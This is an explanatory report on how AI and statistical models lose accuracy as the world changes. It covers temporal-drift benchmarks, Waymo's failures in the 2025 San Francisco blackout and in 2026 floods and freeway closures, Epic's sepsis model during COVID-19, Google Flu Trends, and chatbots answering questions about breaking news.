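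On yearbook photos and reviews, the models that were most accurate on current data often degraded fastest. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the models learning fine details that separate the classes well in one period but change soon afterwards. When trained on data through 1970, a convolutional network relied mainly on two small spots at the eyes, while a fully connected network used the whole picture. This resembles reliance on shortcut features, but the researchers did not isolate the details responsible, and the model types also differed in size.

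The convolutional networks lost the most points but were still the most accurate on later years. They also started further above the 50% that guessing gives. A model that starts at 93% can lose 43 points before it does no better than guessing, while one that starts at 69% can lose only 19. The large convolutional network lost about 32% of its margin over guessing, the small fully connected network about 37%, and the pretrained network with the smallest decay in points about 50%. By this measure the convolutional networks were among the more robust models.

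Among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, the recurrent networks started with slightly lower errors than the word-averaging models (0.86 against 0.88) but had higher errors on later reviews (1.10 against 0.99). At the three later cutoffs in the study's table, the recurrent networks stayed more accurate. A firm that retrains every year or two would therefore have had little reason to give them up.

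The training date could matter more than the type of model. Convolutional networks trained on yearbooks through 1944 lost 16.7 points of accuracy on later years, but those trained through 1978 gained 5.3, because the 1978 portraits were harder to classify than most of the later ones.

All the text models trained for these tasks used word representations from RoBERTa, a language network released in 2019, so even a classifier with a cutoff of 2000 relied on a network that had learned from much later text. Holzinger and Colletti mention this as a reason for the low decay on abstracts. A model built entirely from data available in 2000 might have lost accuracy faster.

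### Predicting the next model from past ones

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, asked whether developers could prepare a model for the future using only past data. They first trained one language model on news from January 2012 and never updated it, and updated another every month. On later news, the static model's perplexity was about 30% higher than the updated model's. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so the static model gave the correct next word about 23% less probability, as a geometric average.

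If a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, moved steadily from one update to the next, developers could extend the trend. Write θₜ for the parameters after training on period t. The simplest extrapolation adds a multiple α of the latest change:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta_t+\alpha\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

Madaan and colleagues compared this with averaging past models and with keeping the latest one. The table gives average accuracy over the following three to ten years, depending on the collection.

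| Method | Yearbook portraits | News topics | Paper subjects | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 92.6% | 70.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| One model trained on all past data | 92.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% | 32.8% |
| Average of past models | 87.3% | 68.8% | 41.1% | 28.6% |
| Extrapolation | 81.8% | 66.3% | 40.7% | 12.5% |

No method consistently beat the latest model. Two did slightly better on one collection each, by margins within the noise. Shrinking all the latest model's parameters by about 4% lowered average perplexity on news text over two years slightly, from 7.58 to 7.56, but gave no real improvement on the four collections in the table.

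Extrapolation fails partly because different sets of parameters can give a neural network the same predictions. For example, swapping two of its internal units, along with their connections, changes the list of parameters but no predictions. The difference between two successive models can therefore reflect accidents of training as well as changes in the world. In a simulation with a smooth trend, Madaan and colleagues could extrapolate a linear regression, which has only one best set of parameters, but not a neural network. Starting each period's training from the previous model made the parameters change more smoothly, but extrapolation still did worse than the latest model. Even when they used future data to choose α, the best value kept changing and was sometimes negative, meaning that moving backwards would have worked better.

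Extrapolation can succeed when the change follows a simple rule. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) tested a method on two interlocking crescents of points that rotated by 18 degrees at each step. After training on the first 15 positions, the method was over 97% accurate on the next five, with networks of up to eight billion parameters. The paper notes that real benchmarks typically have no such known path. Liu, Miller and colleagues consider that predicting all the parameters of even a moderately large network takes too much computation, so in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) they average models from past periods, giving more weight to those they project to be closest to the future. This still requires an assumption about how the trend will continue.

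### Suicide-risk models at two hospital systems

Hospitals often can't retrain a model every year, because experts must label new cases and regulators may have to approve the change. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed ADAPT, a method for building a model that stays accurate for longer. They tested it on the records of 412,943 patients with mental-health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham in Boston and 235,097 at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina. The task was to predict whether a patient would attempt suicide within a year of a randomly chosen visit.

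ADAPT has three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to half of the current year's data. Each model is a list of weights on facts such as past diagnoses and prescriptions.
2. Form every weighted average of these models, and keep those that predict the other half of the current data well enough. These represent the plausible futures.
3. Choose the model whose worst result across those futures is best, compared with simply using the current year's model.

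An approximation simplifies the third step to finding the member of the set closest to the current year's model. The method needs only the old models' weights, so a hospital doesn't have to keep or share old patient records.

Xiong and colleagues measured ageing by comparing an old model with one built by the same method in the year of the test. For models that are Δ years old, the *ageing effect* is

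$$A(\Delta)=\frac{1}{T-\Delta}\sum_{t=\Delta+1}^{T}\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_t-\mathrm{AUC}_{t-\Delta}}{\mathrm{AUC}_t-0.5}$$

Here T is the number of years, and both AUCs are measured on patients from year t. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the formula gives the share of a new model's skill that the old model lacks. If a new model has an AUC of 0.80 and an old one 0.77, the old one lacks 0.03/0.30, or 10%, of the new one's skill. Comparing both models on the same patients removes the effect of some years being easier to predict than others.

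| Method | AUC when new, Mass General Brigham | Skill lost after 8 years, Mass General Brigham | AUC when new, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 7.7% | 0.846 |
| All past data pooled | 0.800 | 12.1% | 0.818 |
| Borrowing from similar past years (TransGLM) | 0.794 | 18.0% | 0.821 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | over 17% | 0.799 |
| Guarding against every past year (Maximin) | 0.730 | 5.2% | 0.749 |

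All the models came from Mass General Brigham, so the Duke test also involved a change of hospital. After two years, ADAPT had lost 2.6% of its skill at each hospital system. The current-year model lost 11.5% at Duke in the same time, and the TransGLM model lost 24.8% there after eight years. Maximin lost the least over eight years, only 1.8% at Duke, but it was the least accurate method to begin with.

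The researchers also tested models from different years on patients from 2020. At Mass General Brigham, ADAPT's AUC stayed between 0.862 and 0.909, even for models a decade old. The pooled model's AUC was 0.888 when its data ran to 2019, but 0.824 when its data ended in 2015. The years 2015 and 2016 span a change in the diagnosis codes that American hospitals use. Using the 2015 model instead of the 2016 one lowered ADAPT's AUC by only 0.006, compared with 0.017 for TransGLM.

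These results are good evidence that ADAPT slows ageing on this task, but the study built models for 11 years, so the eight-year figures rest on only three pairs of models. The method also assumes that the future will be roughly a mixture of past years and that the mix of patients will stay the same. Xiong and colleagues say that unprecedented events, such as a new pandemic, would require other strategies.

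### Rates of decay in different fields

In an earlier benchmark, *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested 13 training methods on six tasks and found that none was consistently better than ordinary training. The table compares their results for ordinary training across fields.

| Task | Test period | Score in training years | Score in test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from yearbook portraits | From 1970 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
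| Land use, from satellite images | 2016–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2014–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2014–2019 | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Topic, from news headlines | 2016–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Subject, from titles of papers | Later years, to 2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

Yao and colleagues report an average fall of 20%, although the figures in this table average about 15%. Neither number is an estimate for AI systems in general, because the researchers included only datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out a rainfall dataset because models did almost as well on later months as on earlier ones.

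News models lost nine points of accuracy within three years, and yearbook models lost 18 over four decades, which suggests that news changes much faster than school portraits. Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily, though, so dividing the loss by the number of years would be misleading. In the worst of the three test years for news, accuracy was only 1.7 points below the three-year average, so more than half of the fall had already happened in the first year. For satellite images, accuracy averaged 54.1% over two years but was 46.0% in the worse year, so it must have been about 62% in the other, higher than in the training years.

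Rates of decay can differ as much within a field as between fields. Yao and colleagues' model for deaths in hospital lost about 44% of its skill above guessing within six years, while Xiong and colleagues' pooled model lost 12% in eight, possibly because Yao and colleagues used raw diagnosis codes, which change over time, and Xiong and colleagues grouped related codes into broader diagnoses. The results for deaths also varied widely between training runs. For research papers, Yao and colleagues' model, which sorted titles into 172 categories, lost eight points of accuracy, while Holzinger and Colletti's models, which sorted titles and abstracts into seven subjects, lost about 0.03 of AUC. Rates of decay therefore depend on the task, inputs and measure, and can't safely be applied to another system in the same field.

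Accuracy can rise as well as fall over time. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Scores fell over time on predicting citations between scientific papers and rose on questions about news articles. They then tested 19 open models on 12 datasets and found that the latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's. Using it instead of the average of all past years cut the prediction error by about a third.

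### What the 91% figure measured

The often-repeated claim that 91% of AI models degrade over time comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They tested 128 pairs, matching each of four standard methods with each of 32 datasets. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. For each pair, they repeatedly trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date and tested it on data from a random later time. They saw degradation in 91% of the pairs.

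The figure is therefore a share of simulated pairs of methods and datasets, none of which was a system in use. It does not show how much accuracy the models lost or how quickly, and the paper gives no minimum increase in error that counted as degradation. The pairs are also far from independent, because 26 of the 32 datasets are about airports or stocks.

Some models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, a neural network did well for a year and then failed badly, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Some errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so a model could do worse at six months old than at twelve.

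A static model gives the same output for the same input however old it is, so its expected error can change only if the cases or their correct answers change. Vela and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that ageing is separate from drift in the data. But their results do show that a shift too small to notice in the data can ruin one model's accuracy without harming another's, so the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose.

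### Why these benchmarks miss sudden and rare events

Sudden changes are scarce in these benchmarks partly because researchers excluded them. Vela and colleagues used only datasets without abrupt changes, to study failures that users would not expect. Yao and colleagues required gradual shifts, so they excluded a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where performance dropped suddenly in 2017. On that task, a model trained only on earlier years scored 0.36, compared with 0.72 for one whose training data included later years.

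Averaging hides short failures in the remaining data. A model that is 90% accurate all year except for two weeks at 50% still scores about 88.5% for the year. Errors on rare cases, such as the record-breaking readings in the weather studies, also barely affect the average. Holzinger and Colletti partly avoided this problem in the Amazon reviews by weighting each star rating equally, so that errors on rare low ratings still counted. This works only for rare groups that researchers identify in advance.

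The benchmarks also organise their results by the model's age, but age matters less when a change is sudden. When data drifts gradually, a one-year-old model usually does better than a five-year-old one, but after a sudden change both may fail on the same day, and a model trained the week before may do no better. In a drift matrix, accuracy then drops at the same column in every row for a model trained before the change.

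Xiong and colleagues simulated such a break by abruptly changing the relation between inputs and outcomes at the eighth of 15 periods. The larger the break, the worse models trained before it performed afterwards. ADAPT declined more slowly than the other methods. Methods that pooled all past data or borrowed from similar years worked well before the break, but their accuracy dropped sharply after it.

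## What happened when deployed systems met sudden changes

Dated benchmarks leave out most sudden changes, so evidence on how people respond to them comes mainly from records of individual failures. A few are detailed enough to show how long each stage took between the change and the repair of the system.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in San Francisco when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city on 20 December 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had planned for this, and its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and it waits at the junction until someone replies.

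Waymo (2026) described the day in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its state regulators. SFMTA gave the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. In the timeline below, the entries for 2:20, 5:28 and 6 to 8 p.m. come from the city and the rest from Waymo.

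| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
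| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals in the first hours, though firefighters had already found one of the cars in their way at 2:20. Waymo suspended service three and a half hours after that, 55 minutes after the surge in requests. At the same time, it stepped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot, but the city's reports of problem cars peaked over the next two hours. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still out.

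On 23 December, Waymo announced in *Autonomously navigating the real world* a fleet-wide software update that would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By 30 January, Waymo could mark a region as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests, and had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The lasting fix took longer than any other stage. Waymo announced it within three days of the outage, but the filing shows only that it was in place within 41 days.

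The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them drove in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Waymo said that more than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. It also said that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so dividing the number of stops by the number of signals crossed doesn't give a failure rate for dark signals. The city recorded 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

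### A human fallback sized for isolated outages

The driving software could handle a dark signal, but there were not enough people to answer all the requests at once. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution in its early days and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. A few cars need help when one junction loses power, but hundreds may need it in the same hour when a third of the city does. Because one outage can cause so many requests, the average number per day is a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs.

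A queue can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. Suppose ten assistants take 30 seconds over each request, and so can answer 20 a minute together. Few cars wait long if 15 requests arrive each minute, but at 25 a minute the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has not published its staffing for that night. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a figure of about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February, or one for every 43.

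Waymo's hotline for emergency workers was also overloaded. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. At 5:32 p.m., the city sent driverless-car companies an electronic message telling them to avoid the area around a fire, but a Waymo car then blocked a fire crew on its way there. A dispatcher trying to get the car moved was still on hold 21 minutes after the message.

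During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

Several outside experts first suspected a different cause, telling Axios that the blackout had probably cut the cellular connection between the cars and the remote assistants. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith considered this possibility and two others: the cars may have rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo may have managed the queue of requests badly. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants helped them could matter.

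Overload is the best-supported explanation. Waymo gave this explanation in December and again at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, and both changes it reported in January address overload. But the evidence comes from Waymo, and a lost connection could still have stranded some cars. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that Waymo apologised at the hearing but declined to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to cars was, or when it would have more capacity.

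People also disagreed about how unusual the event was. Waymo called it a "novel challenge". Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Waymo was familiar with power cuts but had not dealt with one that affected so many of its cars at once.

The updates for blackouts may not help with other sudden demands on the fleet. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events.

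### Flooded roads and closed freeways in 2026

Waymo's recall reports to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), date two further problems. The first began on 20 April 2026 in San Antonio, Texas, on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but its software responded wrongly by slowing down and driving on. The flood swept the car into a creek.

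Waymo responded the same day by limiting where and when its cars could drive if flooding was more likely on faster roads. Four days later it decided on a recall, which for Waymo means changing software and operating rules rather than bringing cars to a garage. On 6 May it was still working on the permanent fix.

The stopgap failed on 20 May, when a car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alerts, so restrictions that depended on a warning could not help. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), Waymo did not carry passengers in San Antonio again until September, after updating its software to detect floodwater better and react faster to changing weather. The return to service took about five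 months, compared with less than a day for the stopgap.

The second problem was freeway construction, which can close a lane that was open the day before. The dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A Waymo car in Phoenix drives past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone |
| 19 April | Five more such entries occur in Phoenix |
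| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee begins a review and restricts freeway driving until it has changed its operations |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into closed freeway lanes |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
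| 29 June | All the affected cars have the new software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

Waymo took nine days to begin its review after the first entry, but only one day after the seven entries in May. The new software was ready four weeks after the second set of restrictions, and installing it took another two weeks. Because Waymo owns the cars and can update them remotely, it did not have to wait for owners to bring them in.

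Waymo's first fix was too narrow. After the Phoenix entries, the company improved how its cars got information about freeway closures and responded to them, but the cars near San Francisco then entered closed lanes in a different way. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

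The update did not end the problem. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 entries to 5 November, more than four months after the last car received the update. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that state officials cited these entries and another incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101. It also restricted freeway driving in other states while it reviewed the cars' performance.

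The longest stage is therefore still unfinished seven months after the first entry in Phoenix. When failures are this rare, a few months without one are weak evidence that a fix has worked.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, a hospital switched off its sepsis model within weeks. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many American hospitals used a model from the records company Epic that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis from information such as vital signs and laboratory results, and alerted staff when the risk was high.

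COVID-19 reached these hospitals in March 2020. It often causes fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital deactivated the model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. The paper explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift. The model's inputs also changed, because hospitals postponed routine operations and a larger share of their patients were seriously ill.

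*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) found that total daily alerts rose by 43% after the pandemic began, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level (1.43/0.65). The study counted all alerts without separating correct ones from false ones, so it cannot show how many of the extra alerts were false. Some of the extra alerts probably occurred because the remaining patients were sicker.

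Staff could notice this problem without waiting for final diagnoses because alerts became more frequent. If the model had instead started missing more cases, nobody would have noticed until someone compared its scores with later diagnoses. Michigan also had a committee with the authority to switch the model off, and clinicians could still look for sepsis themselves.

A lasting fix took much longer. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The overhaul followed wider criticism, so the need to adapt to COVID-19 does not fully explain the delay of more than two years. In another 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested the model on Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019 and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Switching it off in 2020 therefore did less harm than switching off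 an accurate model would have, and restoring its earlier performance would not have been enough.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is an early example of a model failing in opposite directions. It estimated flu levels from people's web searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the share of doctor visits that involved flu-like illness, but its figures were one to two weeks old. Google could publish estimates about a day after the searches.

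| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2009 | A new H1N1 flu virus appears in the United States, and Google's estimates are far too low during the first wave |
| September 2009 | Google revises the model |
| August 2011 | A long run of estimates that are too high begins |
| February 2013 | *Nature* reports that Google's latest peak estimate was about twice the CDC's figure |
| October 2013 | Google revises the model again |
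| August 2015 | Google stops publishing the estimates |

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) analysed the failures of Google Flu Trends. Google had selected search terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some will match by chance and others because they are popular in winter, when flu is also common. A model built on such terms partly detects winter, and this one did badly when a pandemic began in spring.

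The later overestimates were more persistent, and Lazer and colleagues found that Google's figure was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that changes to Google's search engine were partly responsible. For example, Google had begun suggesting related searches, so people might search for flu treatments without being any more likely to have flu. Google blamed heavy news coverage of flu, which could also have led healthy people to search. Either explanation would be concept drift, because the same number of searches would indicate less illness than before.

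The correct figures arrived within about two weeks, but the second revision came more than two years after the overestimates began. Finding the fault and changing the model took far longer than waiting for them. During that time, a simple projection from the CDC's two-week-old figures would have had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's estimates. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data still contained useful information. Google could have kept its search-based estimates and used the delayed figures to correct them.

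### The limits of case reports

These cases became public because people could see the failures. Stranded cars are easy to film, while a lender's poor estimate or a chatbot's outdated answer about breaking news may leave no public record. Failures that users notice quickly are also more likely to produce a detailed timeline, so the delays in published cases may be shorter than usual. But journalists and regulators have more reason to investigate a slow, damaging response than a quick one, which could make the published delays longer than usual. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

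There is also no count of the changes that systems handled well. Waymo said that its confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages but did not say how many. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven driverless-vehicle companies answered questions from Senator Edward Markey, but none disclosed how often remote assistants have to help. Without such figures, nobody can calculate how often a sudden change leads to failure or compare companies' records.

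The number of failures is uncertain. Electrek (2026) reported that a Waymo car had an earlier flood incident in San Antonio, about two weeks before the one on 20 April, but the chronology in the recall report starts with the later incident. San Francisco officials believe they undercounted problems during the blackout because staff were busy with the emergency. SFCTA's summary of the March hearing overstated the number of stalled robotaxis as more than 1,500. Waymo had reported 1,593 stops, but by only 829 cars.

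Case reports also lack a comparison with what would have happened without the AI system. During the blackout, the city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most of those calls did not involve driverless cars. SFMTA acknowledged that it was hard to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the outage. Human drivers also cause jams when traffic lights fail, and the record does not show how much of the congestion would have occurred without Waymo.

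Several causes often act together, as in a forecasting error in January 2026. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) reviews the demand forecasts for a severe winter storm made by PJM, the company that runs the power grid for much of the eastern United States. On 22 January, PJM forecast a peak demand of about 147,300 megawatts for the morning of 27 January. Demand never exceeded about 140,000 megawatts during the storm or the cold days after it, so the forecast was at least 5% too high.

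PJM gave two reasons for the forecast error. The effective temperature on 27 January, which allows for conditions such as wind, was 6°F warmer than forecast, and extended closures of schools and government offices also affected demand. The closures were hard to include even in the next-day forecast, because PJM must publish it by 1 p.m. and schools usually announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. This timing would affect learned and hand-built models alike. PJM was still studying how much closures change demand, so it could not yet say how much of the error came from each cause.

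Some of the missing figures already exist. Waymo sends the California Public Utilities Commission quarterly data on its cars' stops, but claims that the data are confidential. It released the totals for the blackout voluntarily. San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such claims and publish the number, duration and location of stops. With those records, researchers could also study the outages and emergencies in which few cars got stuck.

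## How language models respond to events after their training

Waymo had to install new software before its cars handled freeway closures differently. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can use news within hours without any change to the model. A person or a search engine only has to add a report of the event to the text the model is processing.

### Training and the prompt

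A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens before it. Developers train it by fitting its parameters, also called weights, to a vast collection of text. A trained model can therefore name a country's president without looking anything up. The collection contains little or nothing from after a date called the *training cutoff*. Developers can change the weights after release, but otherwise the model stays the same until the next version replaces it.

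The faster way to give a model new information is through the prompt, which is all the text available to it when it answers: the user's question, the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any documents. If the prompt includes a report of yesterday's election, the model can name the winner, because its predictions depend on the prompt as well as the weights. Chatbots with web search add such information automatically by writing a search query, fetching pages and putting extracts into the prompt before the model answers. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. It doesn't change the weights, so the system has to find the report again for the next conversation.

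Putting news in the prompt can turn concept drift into covariate shift, just as adding the unemployment rate to a lender's model can. The right answer to "Has the United States captured Nicolás Maduro?" changed from no to yes on 3 January 2026. But the right answer to such a question still usually agrees with reliable news reports, so the model can rely on that relation if the prompt includes that day's reports.

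### How old the training data are

Even a newly released model has training data that are several months old. Two of the developers' own model pages, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, give exact or approximate cutoffs. In the table, the cutoffs for the newest models come from the software directory TrustList, in *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Those for the other three models come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026).

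| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | 19 May 2026 | about 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | almost 5 |
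| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 20 April 2026 | about 12 |

A newer model doesn't always have much newer data. GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September (Digital Matters, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) and its successor on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The releases were 75 days apart, but the models' data cutoffs were only 18 days apart. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all have a cutoff of January 2026 (Anthropic, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*).

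A model's training data keep ageing while it is in use. Anthropic plans to keep Claude Fable 5 available until at least 9 June 2027, more than 16 months after its training data end in January 2026. Anyone still using it then will depend on the prompt for everything that has happened since the data ended.

### Chatbots on the day of Maduro's capture

Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about the US capture of Maduro, then president of Venezuela, hours after it happened. News organisations had already published accurate reports. According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's chatbot handled the question, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had caused confusion. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported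 the premise and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025.

*Wired* described such errors as expected behaviour for models with a training cutoff. The version of ChatGPT it tested had a cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months before the raid. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disputes that explanation. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, the chatbot searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the old training data cannot be the whole explanation. The Tow Center concluded that the system was inconsistent about when it searched.

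Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, got a correct answer from ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett's test. He supposed that OpenAI's staff had patched the problem by hand. That is possible, but an automatic system that searches only on some attempts would produce the same result. A handful of questions can't distinguish between these explanations or show how often chatbots fail on breaking news.

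### Why an available search may go unused

Searching takes computing power and slows the answer, so most platforms don't search for every question. According to CJR, an automatic routing system decides when to search, based on the question and its context. Companies do not disclose how their routing works. A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it fewer computing resources.

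Unprecedented events may be especially hard for a system that decides when to search. The wording of a question about today's weather makes it clear that the answer requires current information. But a question that takes an invasion for granted looks like a mistake to a model whose training data don't mention one. If the system relies on the model's stored knowledge to judge whether that knowledge is sufficient, it is least likely to search when the world has changed most. This would explain why models deny that real events happened, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

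A system could avoid this error by treating the question as evidence that the event happened. Suppose a model estimates from its training data that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance the United States has captured Maduro since the cutoff, and that people are 500 times as likely to ask why it happened if it has happened. Once someone asks, the odds that it happened are (1/999) × 500, or about 0.5, which is a probability of about one in three. These numbers are invented, but they show that a question can justify a search even when the event seemed very unlikely beforehand. In this example, a flat denial would be wrong about a third of the time, while an unnecessary search would do little harm.

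### How well chatbots answer when they do search

In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots on news that was usually less than a day old (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). On each of 14 days, they used a language model to write 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages, then put the questions to all the chatbots at the same time with web search on. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20% on average.

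| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

Newer models have replaced most of these chatbots, but the study gives a good measure of how much search contributes. Without search, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. The chatbots still did much better than guessing, probably because background knowledge helped them rule out some options. The multiple-choice format also helped the chatbots with search, since even the best lost 11 to 13% when they had to answer in their own words.

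More than 70% of the errors were retrieval failures, in which the system found the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it found a correct source, it almost always gave the correct answer.

The conditions also favoured the chatbots, because search engines index the BBC well and each question stated the day's date, which a hurried user would rarely do. Results were worst for Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89 to 91% for the other languages. When answering questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often lacked the details in the local report or gave different ones.

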